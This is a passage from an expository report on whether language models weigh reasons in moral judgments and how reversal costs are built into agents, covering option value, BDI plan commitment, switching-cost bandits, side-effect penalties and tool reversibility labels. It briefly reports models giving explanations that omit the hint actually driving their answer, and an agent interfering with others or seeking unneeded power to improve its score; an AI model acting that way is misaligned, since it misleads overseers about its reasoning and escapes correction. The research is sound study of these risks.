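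GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was steadier. The stories made no statistically significant difference to its judgements of other people's everyday behaviour. The other three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, are small, and all four are much weaker than the best current systems. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can make a model get an easy question wrong when it would otherwise answer correctly, but this probably happens less often now than the experiment suggests.

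Researchers also have to decide which details are irrelevant, and this isn't always obvious. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that change people's judgments, including how a case describes the outcome and how closely the people in it are related. A smell should not affect whether someone helps a stranger, but whether it matters that the victim is one's sister is a serious moral question. A model that ignored the relationship would not clearly be reasoning better than people do.

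### Consequences that might affect the choice

A model could resist every distraction and still give too little weight to consequences. One simple check is to present the same dilemma with and without a description of the consequences. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) did this with 14 models and 100 everyday dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, as part of a study of demographic bias. In one dilemma, a teacher discovers that a colleague, who is also a friend, is bullying students. The added text explains that if the teacher stays silent, the bullying will get worse and the teacher will lose their job, and that if the teacher reports it, the friendship will end.

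Most decisions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 16 per cent of the dilemmas, GPT-4o in 13 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 9 per cent. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer most often, in 27 per cent. Two models appeared even more stable than Grok, but they gave usable answers to far fewer of the dilemmas.

This could mean that the models give consequences little weight, or that their original answers already reflected these results, since most readers of the bullying case can guess what silence might lead to. The text also describes a bad result for both options, so the two may roughly cancel out. The answers that did change are hard to interpret too, because Shaw and colleagues' neutral stories show that extra text can alter an answer regardless of what it describes. A better test would add a consequence that nobody could have guessed and that favours only one option.

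Three people also decided each case before and after reading the consequences. Any two of them agreed in only about two-thirds of the cases, and reading the consequences barely increased their agreement. The study doesn't report how often each person changed their mind, so it can't show whether the models respond to consequences more or less than people do.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares people and models more directly. In its cases, two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. The patients are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B has stopped, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The researchers gave these cases to 12 models and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. The models included GPT-5.5,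 Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all released in 2026, though newer models have since come out.

In a closely related set of cases, people and models gave Patient B almost the same average rating for responsibility for the harmful habit, 4.42 out of 5 for people and 4.43 for models. But people gave the kidney to Patient A 68 per cent of the time, while models chose at random in 83 per cent of trials. Models also rated deciding by Patient B's habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7.

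Hosseini and colleagues interpret this gap as a commitment to equal treatment rather than a failure of reasoning. The models' answers are consistent, since someone can blame a smoker for smoking without thinking that smokers should lose their place in the queue. In Raz's terms, the models may be excluding responsibility from the decision, as a tired investor excludes her own assessment. People disagree about whether that is right, so the human majority doesn't settle which answer is better.

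Models do choose between patients when they have other reasons to. In an earlier study by John Dickerson and colleagues, the patients differed in age, general health or number of dependants, and models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar pattern in one model when they tested decisions about hip replacements, where smoking makes infection after surgery more likely. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the non-smoker in 85 per cent of these trials, although it had always chosen at random for kidneys. It apparently took smoking into account when smoking affected the outcome. Most other models still chose at random.

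The models' ratings also depended more than people's on what Patient B could have known. When Patient B had no easy way to learn that the habit was dangerous, the models' rating of responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7. People's average ratings varied by only about 0.4. Negligence in law depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and by that standard the models' answers are easier to defend than people's.

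The gap between models and people depends partly on how the questions are asked. Each model answered many similar questions in one conversation, as the human participants had. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent. The lower figure was still about twice the human rate, but the fall suggests that some of the models' consistency came from repeating their earlier answers.

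### Whether stated reasons drive the choice

All these models can explain their choices fluently, but an explanation is evidence of weighing only if the reasons in it helped produce the choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between explanations and choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs.

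The researchers classified the reasoning using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles at stages 5 and 6. Other language models did the classifying and put 86 per cent of the responses in stages 5 and 6, where only about 20 per cent of adults typically reason.

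Kasat and colleagues then compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the stage that best fitted its chosen action. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), so reasons and choices usually matched. The largest mismatches were in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which tended to cite lofty principles but make more conventional choices. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and see it as evidence for "moral ventriloquism", the broader hypothesis that training has taught models to sound principled without the moral development that such language normally reflects.

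The mismatches are fairly weak evidence for this hypothesis, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons rather than their actions, and thought that two people at the same stage could disagree about whether to steal the drug. The matches don't prove much either, because the association would be just as strong if a model chose first and then wrote reasons to suit its choice.

Changing the order of reasoning and choice helps distinguish these possibilities. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The models reasoned before choosing in some runs and explained their choice afterwards in others. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as "save the greatest number", which it counted as consequentialist,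 and "save the vulnerable", which it counted as deontological.

Models gave mostly deontological reasons before choosing but mostly consequentialist explanations afterwards, so the explanations are not a straightforward report of the reasoning a model would have done beforehand. The difference doesn't show which set of reasons, if either, produced the choices. Some of the labels are also debatable, since a person might save the vulnerable for the consequentialist reason that they would suffer most.

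Every model tested gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, as one would expect if the models took the number of lives into account. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, date from 2025 or earlier.

The clearest way to find out whether a reason matters is to change the real cause of an answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that newer models trained to reason at length also often failed to mention a hint they had used.

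Hosseini and colleagues found a much closer match between reasons and choices in the kidney cases. In 97 per cent of the 279 trials where a model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random, the written reasoning acknowledged that responsibility and then set it aside in the name of fairness. The researchers identified these reasons mainly by searching for keywords, and two of the five models supplied only an explanation written for the reader. They did not edit the reasoning to see whether the choice would change.

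People's explanations can also fail to match their choices. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 people to complete a survey on moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When the participants read their answers aloud, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

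## What it costs to change a decision

The dilemmas in those tests end as soon as someone has chosen. Outside a test, people can often change their minds, and part of choosing well is knowing what that would cost. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a musical. A favourite artist then announces a concert in the Washington area. Suppose that the concert clashes with the trip and that the following is also true:

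- The hotel will cancel the room for a fee, which restores the earlier state.
- The traveller sold a guitar to pay for the trip, and the buyer won't return it. A similar guitar would compensate for the loss without restoring the original.
- The traveller turned down a weekend's paid work, and someone else now has the job. That option disappeared while the plan stood.
- Comparing the two evenings and making new arrangements takes time and thought, which is the effort of reconsideration.
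- A friend in New York relied on the plan and took a day off work to meet the train.

All of these are reversal costs. The friend's day off is wasted, so a traveller who counts only their own losses will underestimate the total.

It can be sensible to stick with a mistaken decision when reversing it would take too much effort. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, imagines a shopper in a supermarket queue who notices that the toothpaste in the basket costs five cents more than a better brand. The shopper should have picked the other tube, but going back for it may not be worth the trouble.

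Even thinking about a change can make people less satisfied with what they chose. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) describes a diner who orders salmon after much hesitation and then sees delicious dishes arrive at nearby tables. Changing the order would cause fuss and embarrassment. The more alternatives the diner considers, the less satisfying the salmon may be, much as the photography students liked their prints less when they could still swap them.

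### Sunk costs and serious harms

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. For the shopper, the walk to the queue is a sunk cost, and the walk back to the shelf is a reversal cost. Only the walk back should affect the decision. If the theatre ticket cost 150 dollars and the traveller can resell it for 60, the other 90 dollars are a sunk cost whichever show the traveller attends.

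Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest, so the expense is sunk once made. A firm should therefore be cautious before buying a machine that nobody else would want. Once it has bought the machine, the price is no reason to keep using it.

Past effort can still help predict what someone will do. Richard Holton, a philosopher who studies willpower, suggests in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that people who have suffered while resisting cigarettes may resist the next one because they don't want to waste the effort. Most economists would call this reasoning irrational, but a smoker who knows it works may reasonably expect to keep resisting.

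Irreversibility is also different from severity. Popping a balloon is irreversible but hardly matters. A clerk who sends a family's savings to the wrong account has made a grave error, but the bank may be able to correct it by the evening. An agent that asked for permission before every irreversible step would ask about many trivial ones. If it considered only severity, it would not distinguish the bank error from equally serious harm that can't be undone, such as the damage from a fire.

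Whether an action can be reversed depends on the means available. A technician with the right software may be able to recover a deleted photograph that its owner can't. Reversing an action also doesn't always reverse its effects. An engineer who cuts off a hospital's electricity can switch it back on, but that won't revive a patient who died in the meantime.

### The value of keeping options open

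The flight example from the start of the report shows how reversal cost affects expected value. Suppose the old ticket is worth 100, a seat on the next flight 120, and no flight 0. There is a 70 per cent chance that the next flight has a seat, and the airline charges 2 to check.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the old ticket | 100 | 100 |
| Cancel first | 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 0 | 84 |
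| Check first | 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 − 2 | 112 |

Checking is the best plan because the traveller keeps the old ticket if the next flight is full. Without the fee, this plan would be worth 114, so the traveller should be willing to pay up to 14 for the check. Checking remains the best plan as long as the chance of a seat is between 10 and 98 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the traveller should keep the ticket, and above 98 per cent, the check costs more than the risk it removes.

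Now suppose that the airline will reinstate a cancelled ticket for a fee c. Cancelling first is then worth

0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × (100 − c) = 114 − 0.3c

If reinstatement is free, cancelling first gives 114 and paying for a check is a waste of money. Checking first is better once the reinstatement fee exceeds about 6.67. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly concludes that if a firm can fully reverse an investment, uncertainty about the future doesn't affect when it should invest.

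Option value is the extra value a choice has because it keeps other choices open until more is known. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to analyse the destruction of nature. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

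Some made-up numbers show how the argument works. A road through a forest is worth 50 if the government builds it now and 40 if it builds it in ten years. By then people will know whether the standing forest is worth 80 or 10, which are equally likely. A planner who uses only the forest's average value, 45, will build now, because 50 is more than 45. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 80 and build the road if it doesn't:

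0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60

Waiting is therefore better than building now. The chance to learn raises the value of leaving the forest alone from 45 to 60, so the option value is 15. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible actions too often. This holds even for planners who don't mind risk, so option value is distinct from risk aversion.

Business investment has the same structure. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) argue that a firm deciding when to invest should consider the value of waiting for better information. In a study of how much capacity firms should build, Pindyck wrote that investing "kills" the option to wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in simulations that, with reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. A firm that simply compared benefits and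 costs would invest as soon as the benefits were larger.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the forest example, the government should build the road at once if a ten-year delay would reduce its value from 50 to less than 20. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

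Option value can also be a reason to act early, because doing nothing sometimes closes more options than acting does. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics before the test results arrive, since the doctor can stop the drug later but cannot reverse brain damage. Similarly, a traveller may do better to book a refundable ticket before knowing whether a meeting will go ahead. Suppose the meeting has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead, and the traveller will find out tomorrow. The flight is worth 100 if the meeting happens and nothing otherwise. Booking today means paying a fee of 5, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the flight will sell out overnight.

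- Book today: 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45
- Wait until tomorrow: 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30

The traveller should book today, because the booking is easy to reverse and missing the flight is not. Acting early also makes sense when you would learn nothing by waiting. Someone unsure about a new job may learn more from a trial month than from a year of thinking about it.

### Why people leave most plans alone

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance. There may be too little time to deliberate when the moment to act arrives, and people need to coordinate their actions over time and with each other. His plan to fly home on Sunday lets his wife arrange to meet him. His plans also narrow what he still has to think about. He needs a way to get to the airport, but he can ignore the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then.

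A plan would not help with either problem if its owner reconsidered it every hour. Bratman therefore thinks people should normally leave a plan alone, and he asks what news should make them reconsider it. If the flight no longer exists, they must reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe is impossible. An extra reason in favour of the plan normally changes nothing. Other cases are harder, such as when a theatregoer arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

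Suppose the quartet would be better than the play by 5, but reconsidering would cost 8 in time and disruption. The theatregoer is better off seeing the play, even though a fresh comparison would favour the quartet. But the theatregoer usually can't learn that the gain is only 5 without doing the thinking that costs 8. Deciding first whether to reconsider would only add to the cost.

Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, which they can judge by their long-term results. Imagine 100 occasions on which reconsidering loses a person 5 points, and on ten of them it also reveals an improvement worth 20 points. Someone who always reconsiders ends up with 10 × 20 − 100 × 5 = −300 points. Someone whose habits lead them to reconsider on only 20 occasions, including eight of the ten with an improvement to find, gains 8 × 20 − 20 × 5 = 60 points. Whatever triggers reconsideration has to take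 less effort than full deliberation to be useful, as Cariani notes, so it will sometimes be wrong.

Steady habits also affect what other people do. If someone rarely backs out of lunch appointments, friends will be more willing to make plans with them and to go out of their way to keep those plans. The same reliability helps with long projects, since an author can more easily justify the early sacrifices of writing a book if the first setback is unlikely to end the project.

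### When to reopen a decision

Temptation can also impair people's judgment when they reopen a decision. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention meant to withstand desires the person expects to have later. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which suspends the commitment, from revising it, which changes the commitment. Someone can remember a resolution and the reasons for it without doing either. But under strong temptation, a person who suspends a resolution is very likely to drop it.

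Holton supports this with Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one biscuit at once or two if they waited. Those who could see the biscuits were much worse at waiting. Holton suggests that the sight made them reconsider, though it may simply have made them want the biscuits more.

On his account, a resolution gives someone a strong reason not to reconsider when the only prompt is the desire it was meant to defeat. A craving, for example, is a poor reason for an ex-smoker to reopen the question. Reconsidering is reasonable when the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or when it was trivial and the contrary desire is strong and justified. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, persisting would be mere stubbornness.

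It can also make sense not to reconsider a decision even when there is no temptation to resist. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton describes a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The defenders could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. Instead they decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc, because they expect further attacks and need the time that calculating would take. If they reconsidered, they might find that a single missile was enough, but they have good reason not to reconsider.

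### Whether it is irrational to stick to a plan

One objection is that a rational person should do what now seems best. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar complaint about morality. Suppose that keeping promises generally does good, but breaking one made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Someone who sticks to a decision out of a useful habit of not reconsidering, even when changing it would clearly be better, seems to make the same mistake.

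Bratman accepts part of the objection. If changing course would obviously be worth it, the person must reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their judgement. The habits apply only when this is not obvious. This reply works well for the theatregoer but less well for temptation, where giving in may seem obviously right at the time. The reply then works only if people can tell that their judgement has become unreliable.

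A related objection is that a decision cannot create a reason for itself, a process philosophers call bootstrapping. Cullity imagines someone who decides to take a drug because they mistakenly believe it will cure them. If the decision itself were a reason to take the drug, a slightly harmful drug could become worth taking merely because someone had wrongly decided to take it.

Holton's distinction offers a possible solution. A resolution is a reason not to reopen the question, but once someone reopens it, the resolution is only one consideration among many. So it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should change course, and then carry on anyway, but it need not be irrational to leave the question closed. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the intention not to reconsider just as easily as the original intention. This raises serious doubt about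 whether resolutions work as Holton describes, but it doesn't show that keeping one is irrational.

Others think a person can stay resolute even after a change of judgement. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests treating one's earlier judgement like the opinion of someone who disagrees. A smoker who now thinks one last cigarette would be fine has to take account of having thought otherwise when calmer. The argument is most convincing when the earlier self was better placed to judge. If the later self has learned something important, the disagreement counts for much less.

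The hardest test is a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of sickness and no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner detects the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. By the afternoon there is nothing left to gain from drinking. But someone who foresees this will find it hard to intend to drink, and so won't get the money.

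Edward McClennen argues that a rational person would adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and so would drink the toxin and be rich. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking it would be silly. Ginet, in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, distinguishes this case from ordinary temptation by how people expect to judge a later change of mind. Someone who resolves to stop smoking expects that changing their mind would be an error, while someone who resolves to drink the toxin expects that it would be correct. This explains why people can sensibly hope to stay firm about cigarettes but not about the toxin.

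Bratman, writing in 1992 about planning programs, suggests that designers of machines can avoid the dilemma. A person has to justify both the habit of sticking to decisions and the particular act, and the two justifications can conflict. A designer can choose the habit that gives the best results overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine persist when changing course would be better. But an agent that can discuss whether its own instructions make sense is closer to a person, who has to justify both the habit and the act.

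### Promises and regret

If the traveller promised to visit the friend in New York, cancelling the trip wastes the friend's day off and breaks a promise. A promise can bind even if nobody has yet acted on it. People can also rely on someone who promised nothing, such as a neighbour who has driven a colleague to work every day for years.

Promises are unusual because the person who makes one can't cancel it alone. The traveller needs the friend's agreement, which the friend can give with a word. How easily a promise can be undone therefore depends on who is trying to undo it.

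Holton observes that adults teach children not to reopen the question of what to do once they have promised or knowingly led someone to rely on them. He suggests that leaving the question closed may be a central moral skill. If one neighbour helps another move house in return for help next month, and the second then starts calculating whether to bother, something has already gone wrong, even if the calculation favours helping. Holton calls this having "one thought too many", a phrase from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Promises still give way to emergencies, as in Ross's case of the accident.

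Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that regret can be fitting even when someone has made the right choice. If two obligations conflict, acting on the stronger one doesn't make the other disappear. Someone who lets a friend down to help at an accident has done nothing wrong, but still has reason to explain and make it up to the friend. In later work Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people may try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander.

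In Williams's cases, the person at the accident would make the same choice again and still owes the friend an apology. A decision-maker that dropped the promise from its records once something outweighed it would have no reason to apologise. A consequentialist could reply that regret is useful because it makes people careful, but that someone who chose correctly has nothing to regret. This is plausible if regret means wishing one had chosen differently, but Williams's cases don't involve that wish.

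### Which costs can have a number

Some reversal costs come with a price attached. Others can have a number only if someone decides what it should measure.

| Part of the cost | What a number can measure | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring the earlier state | Fees and hours of work | Damage done before the restoration |
| Compensation | The price of a substitute | Attachment to the original |
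| Lost options | Their expected value | Options nobody thought of |
| Reconsideration | Average time and effort | Whether this particular case deserves it |
| Other people's reliance | Their expenses and lost income | Lost trust, and people nobody knew about |
| A broken promise | Damages | What the promise-breaker still owes after paying |

Even courts have to choose how to measure the cost of a broken agreement. Suppose a couple cancel their wedding caterer, who has spent 300 on food that nobody else will buy and would have made a profit of 200. Damages of 300 would put the caterer back where she was before the agreement, while 500 would put her where she would have been if the couple had kept it.

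A designer can also count the same loss twice. In the flight example, the outcome "no flight" already has a value of 0 because the traveller can't recover the old ticket. Also subtracting 100 for irreversibility would make cancelling look worse than it is. The same mistake is possible with option value, which is already part of the expected value of a plan that includes later choices. A designer needs to add it separately only when the calculation leaves those choices out.

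Putting a price on an obligation can change how people treat it. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000, some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as something they could buy. When the centres abolished the fine, the parents did not go back to being punctual.

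## How reversal costs are built into AI systems

People develop habits of reconsidering decisions over years, but engineers have to build them into a machine deliberately, by expressing some part of the reversal cost as a rule, a penalty, a label or a written instruction.

### Agents that commit to plans

In the late 1980s researchers turned Bratman's theory of planning into a design for software, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are a record of how the world stands, its desires are goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has adopted, together with plans for reaching them. It repeats a short loop:

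1. Observe the world and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions.
3. If so, list the options, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next step of the plan.

The second step determines how firmly the agent sticks to its plans. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared levels of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed quickly.

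Suppose a hole is ten moves away and reconsidering takes as long as one move. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 11 units of time. A cautious agent, which reconsiders before every move, takes 20. But if the hole vanishes after the second move, the bold agent still makes the remaining eight moves, while the cautious agent turns round at once.

In 2001 Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, replaced the fixed setting with a calculation that the agent makes as it goes along:

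value of reconsidering = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent reconsiders if the result is positive and otherwise carries on. In Tileworld, this approach did better than any fixed policy the researchers tried. Bratman's worry that deciding whether to reconsider also takes computation still applies, and the researchers limited that computation by using estimates. They also had to give the agent statistics on how its world changes, which they assumed stayed constant.

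All these agents count only the effort of reconsidering. When a Tileworld agent gives up on a hole, no one else has made plans or given anything up because of its earlier decision.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, adds a price for other people's reliance. When something breaks a plan, the agent can repair it, make a new one or give up. Let V be the value of the best plan now available, and let σ be the cost to others of each action that the agent adds to the old plan or removes from it. Then:

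- Repair: V − loss of quality − cost of repairing − σ × actions changed
- New plan: V − cost of planning − σ × actions changed

Suppose V is 100. Repairing the plan deducts 2 for the repair itself and 10 because the repaired plan is worse, and it changes two actions. Making a new plan deducts 1 and changes eight actions. If nobody relies on the plan, the penalty for each changed action, σ, is 0, so the new plan scores 99 and the repair scores 88. If each change sets other people back by 2, σ is 2, so the repair scores 84 and the new plan scores 83.

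Language models have made it easy to produce new plans. Tewari proves that if replanning costs nothing, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. Bratman gave this as one of two reasons for planning ahead. The other, limited time to think, matters less for a fast machine.

In this model, the damage from a failure also depends on how the plan's steps are linked. If each step of a 12-step trip depends on the one before, a failure at a random step forces the agent to recheck 6.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the trip is three independent chains of four steps, the average is 2.5. The model's weak part is σ, which the person who deploys the agent has to choose. It is also the same for every action, so changing a seat number counts as much as changing the day a friend will be waiting at the station.

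Designers of language-model agents have begun to borrow from the BDI tradition. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent carry out its plan in checked steps and reconsider it only when triggered by something such as new evidence or a failed precondition. A task list alone isn't enough for this. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that the software must also record why a commitment is still active and which events justify dropping it.

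Users may also change their minds while an agent is working. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026), the agent's plan records the result of each subgoal, the resources the agent used to get it, and which later steps use it. If a traveller changes the hotel but keeps the dates, the agent can reuse its flight search.

### A price on every switch

A simpler method does without plans and charges a fixed price for each change of action. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, studied a player who chooses one of several options in each of T rounds, such as which financial adviser to follow each day. The player's total cost is

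Σ (ℓₜ(Xₜ) + 1[Xₜ ≠ Xₜ₋₁])

Here Xₜ is the option chosen in round t, and ℓₜ(Xₜ) is the loss from it, between 0 and 1. The last term is 1 if the player has just switched and 0 otherwise. Suppose following adviser A gives a loss of 0.2 on most days but 0.9 on Wednesday, when following adviser B would give a loss of only 0.1. Moving to B for Wednesday and back to A on Thursday reduces the loss by 0.8 but adds 2 for the two switches, so the player should stay with A.

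The penalty for switching also makes it harder to learn which option is better, because the player sees only the losses of the option chosen. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains this with two options whose losses drift up and down together, one always slightly higher than the other. A player who stays with one option sees only the drift. Over a million rounds with a gap of 0.01, it takes on the order of 10,000 switches to identify the better option. Staying with the worse one also adds 10,000 to the player's losses, 0.01 in each round.

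Dekel and colleagues proved that this is roughly the best anyone can do. In the worst case over T rounds, the player's shortfall against the best single option grows about as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T when switching is free. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 against 1,000. In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026), Gan settled the remaining uncertainty about the rate, which is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options. A player gets more information from each switch by switching at random moments and giving extra weight to the losses just before and after. The usual tactic of staying with one option for a whole block of rounds is not optimal.

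A penalty for switching stops an agent from going back and forth between options, but it treats every decision as one the agent can reverse by accepting the penalty. Later researchers let the penalty depend on the distance between the two options. But distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a choice like canceling a ticket, which takes a second but may be impossible to undo.

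### Penalties for what an action puts out of reach

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues dealt with such one-way changes in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Their penalty compares what the agent can still reach after an action with what it could have reached by doing nothing:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(s₀, s) − R(s₁, s))

The sum runs over all N possible states s of the world. The state after the action is s₁, and s₀ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing on that step. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it can't.

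A small grid world is enough to show how reversal costs can be built into an AI system. The agent moves one cell at a time and permanently breaks a vase if it enters the vase's cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | Start | Vase | Goal |
| Bottom row | Floor | Floor | Floor |

The agent can be in any of the other five cells while the vase is intact, and in any of the six once it is broken. That makes 11 possible states, all reachable from the start. If the agent walks through the vase, it can reach only the six states with a broken vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going round by the bottom row keeps all 11 states reachable, so the penalty is 0.

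Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points and each move subtracts 1. The direct route takes two moves and scores 8, while the detour takes four and scores 6. An agent without the penalty therefore takes the direct route and breaks the vase. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 11, the direct route's score drops to 3 and the agent takes the detour. Any multiplier above 4.4 has the same effect.

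Another version of R shrinks with the number of moves needed to reach a state, so the penalty also covers changes that are slow to undo. With a factor of 0.9 per move, a state four moves away has an R of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing avoids giving the agent a reason to interfere with others. If the penalty compared the world with its starting state instead, the agent would lose points whenever someone else broke something, and it could improve its score by stopping them.

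The formula measures irreversibility but not severity, so a priceless vase and a plastic one both give 5/11. It also counts only the states the agent can reach. If the agent returns a lost vase to an owner who locks it away, the agent can no longer reach many states, and the formula penalizes it for doing the right thing. Nobody can list all the states outside a toy example.

Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of extra goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The penalty for an action is how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. One goal might be to photograph the intact vase, which the agent can't do once the vase breaks. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

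The method was meant to let designers correct their mistakes. Fixing an agent's objective is useless if the agent has already made the right objective unattainable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method led to cautious but effective behaviour even when the extra goals were random. The method also compared well with a reachability method in small grid worlds. Using random goals means nobody has to work out what people value, but it also means the things people value most get no special protection.

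Other researchers trained agents to estimate whether they could return to an earlier state. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the starting point, and the agent abandoned an action when the return looked too unlikely to succeed. In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with a vase and a heap of shards, the change between them is probably irreversible. Both methods work without a list of states but depend on experience. An agent that opened doors but never closed them might class opening a door as irreversible, and an agent may break things while learning which changes are irreversible.

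Most of this work used games and simulated robots. In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied their penalty to a larger game, SafeLife. Agents built on language models then changed the problem, because they act through tools that have names and documentation. A programmer can often say beforehand what a tool does and how to undo it, so several research groups began labeling the tools.

### Labels for tool calls

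*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses much the same four classes of action as *CASEL*: read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action is reversible only if it has an exact inverse, so booking a ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee is compensable.

When a user changes the request while the agent is working, the agent uses the classes to find the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse. It keeps everything before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and replans the rest. The cost of adapting is the cost of compensation plus the work abandoned. Strictly, abandoned work is a sunk cost, so the measure should instead count the cost of redoing it.

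In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed actions discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and preserved far more work. However, it used more tokens (words or parts of words), about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for restarting.

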